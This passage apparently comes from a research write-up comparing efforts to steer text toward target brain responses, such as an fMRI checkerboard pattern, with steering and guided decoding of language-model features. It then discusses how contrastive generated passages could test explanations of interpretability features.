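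The text changed topic at the intended points, but it didn't reliably produce the checkerboard. The text was hard to follow even after ChatGPT's corrections. In one passage, the narrator's first memory of their mother is from when the mother was two and a half. The predictive model was much less accurate on this text than on the GCT stories, probably because the text was so unlike the podcasts. The brain may also be unable to produce a checkerboard on demand. The researchers got closer with a natural story by combining the responses from many moments, giving more weight to those predicted to resemble the target. The result correlated at 0.67 with the checkerboard, but this method didn't require the whole pattern to appear at any single moment.

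The decoding result is weak evidence against guided decoding in general. The researchers didn't use the decoder to activate a single region or try to produce a checkerboard by writing from explanations, so the two methods were never tested on the same task.

Many of these problems would not arise with a feature in a language model. The feature's direction is part of the model being studied, so steering doesn't depend on a direction estimated from noisy scans. A guided decoder can measure each candidate's actual activation instead of relying on a prediction that becomes less accurate as the text gets stranger. If strange text activates the feature, that activation is real, though we may learn little from it about how the feature responds to ordinary text.

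Other problems do carry over. Strong steering ruins the text regardless of the target. Prompted writing also needs a roughly correct explanation of the target, and GPT-4o didn't have one for the number "1" feature in ContextBench.

The paragraphs that include one property and exclude another should transfer best to language-model features, because they depend only on the writer following instructions. They would also be far more informative for a feature than for a brain region. Each GCT participant read two to six of the main stories, too few to test many near misses for every explanation. If two features both seem to respond to places, a researcher could generate hundreds of passages with directions but no place names, and hundreds with place names but no directions, and measure both features on all of them in minutes.
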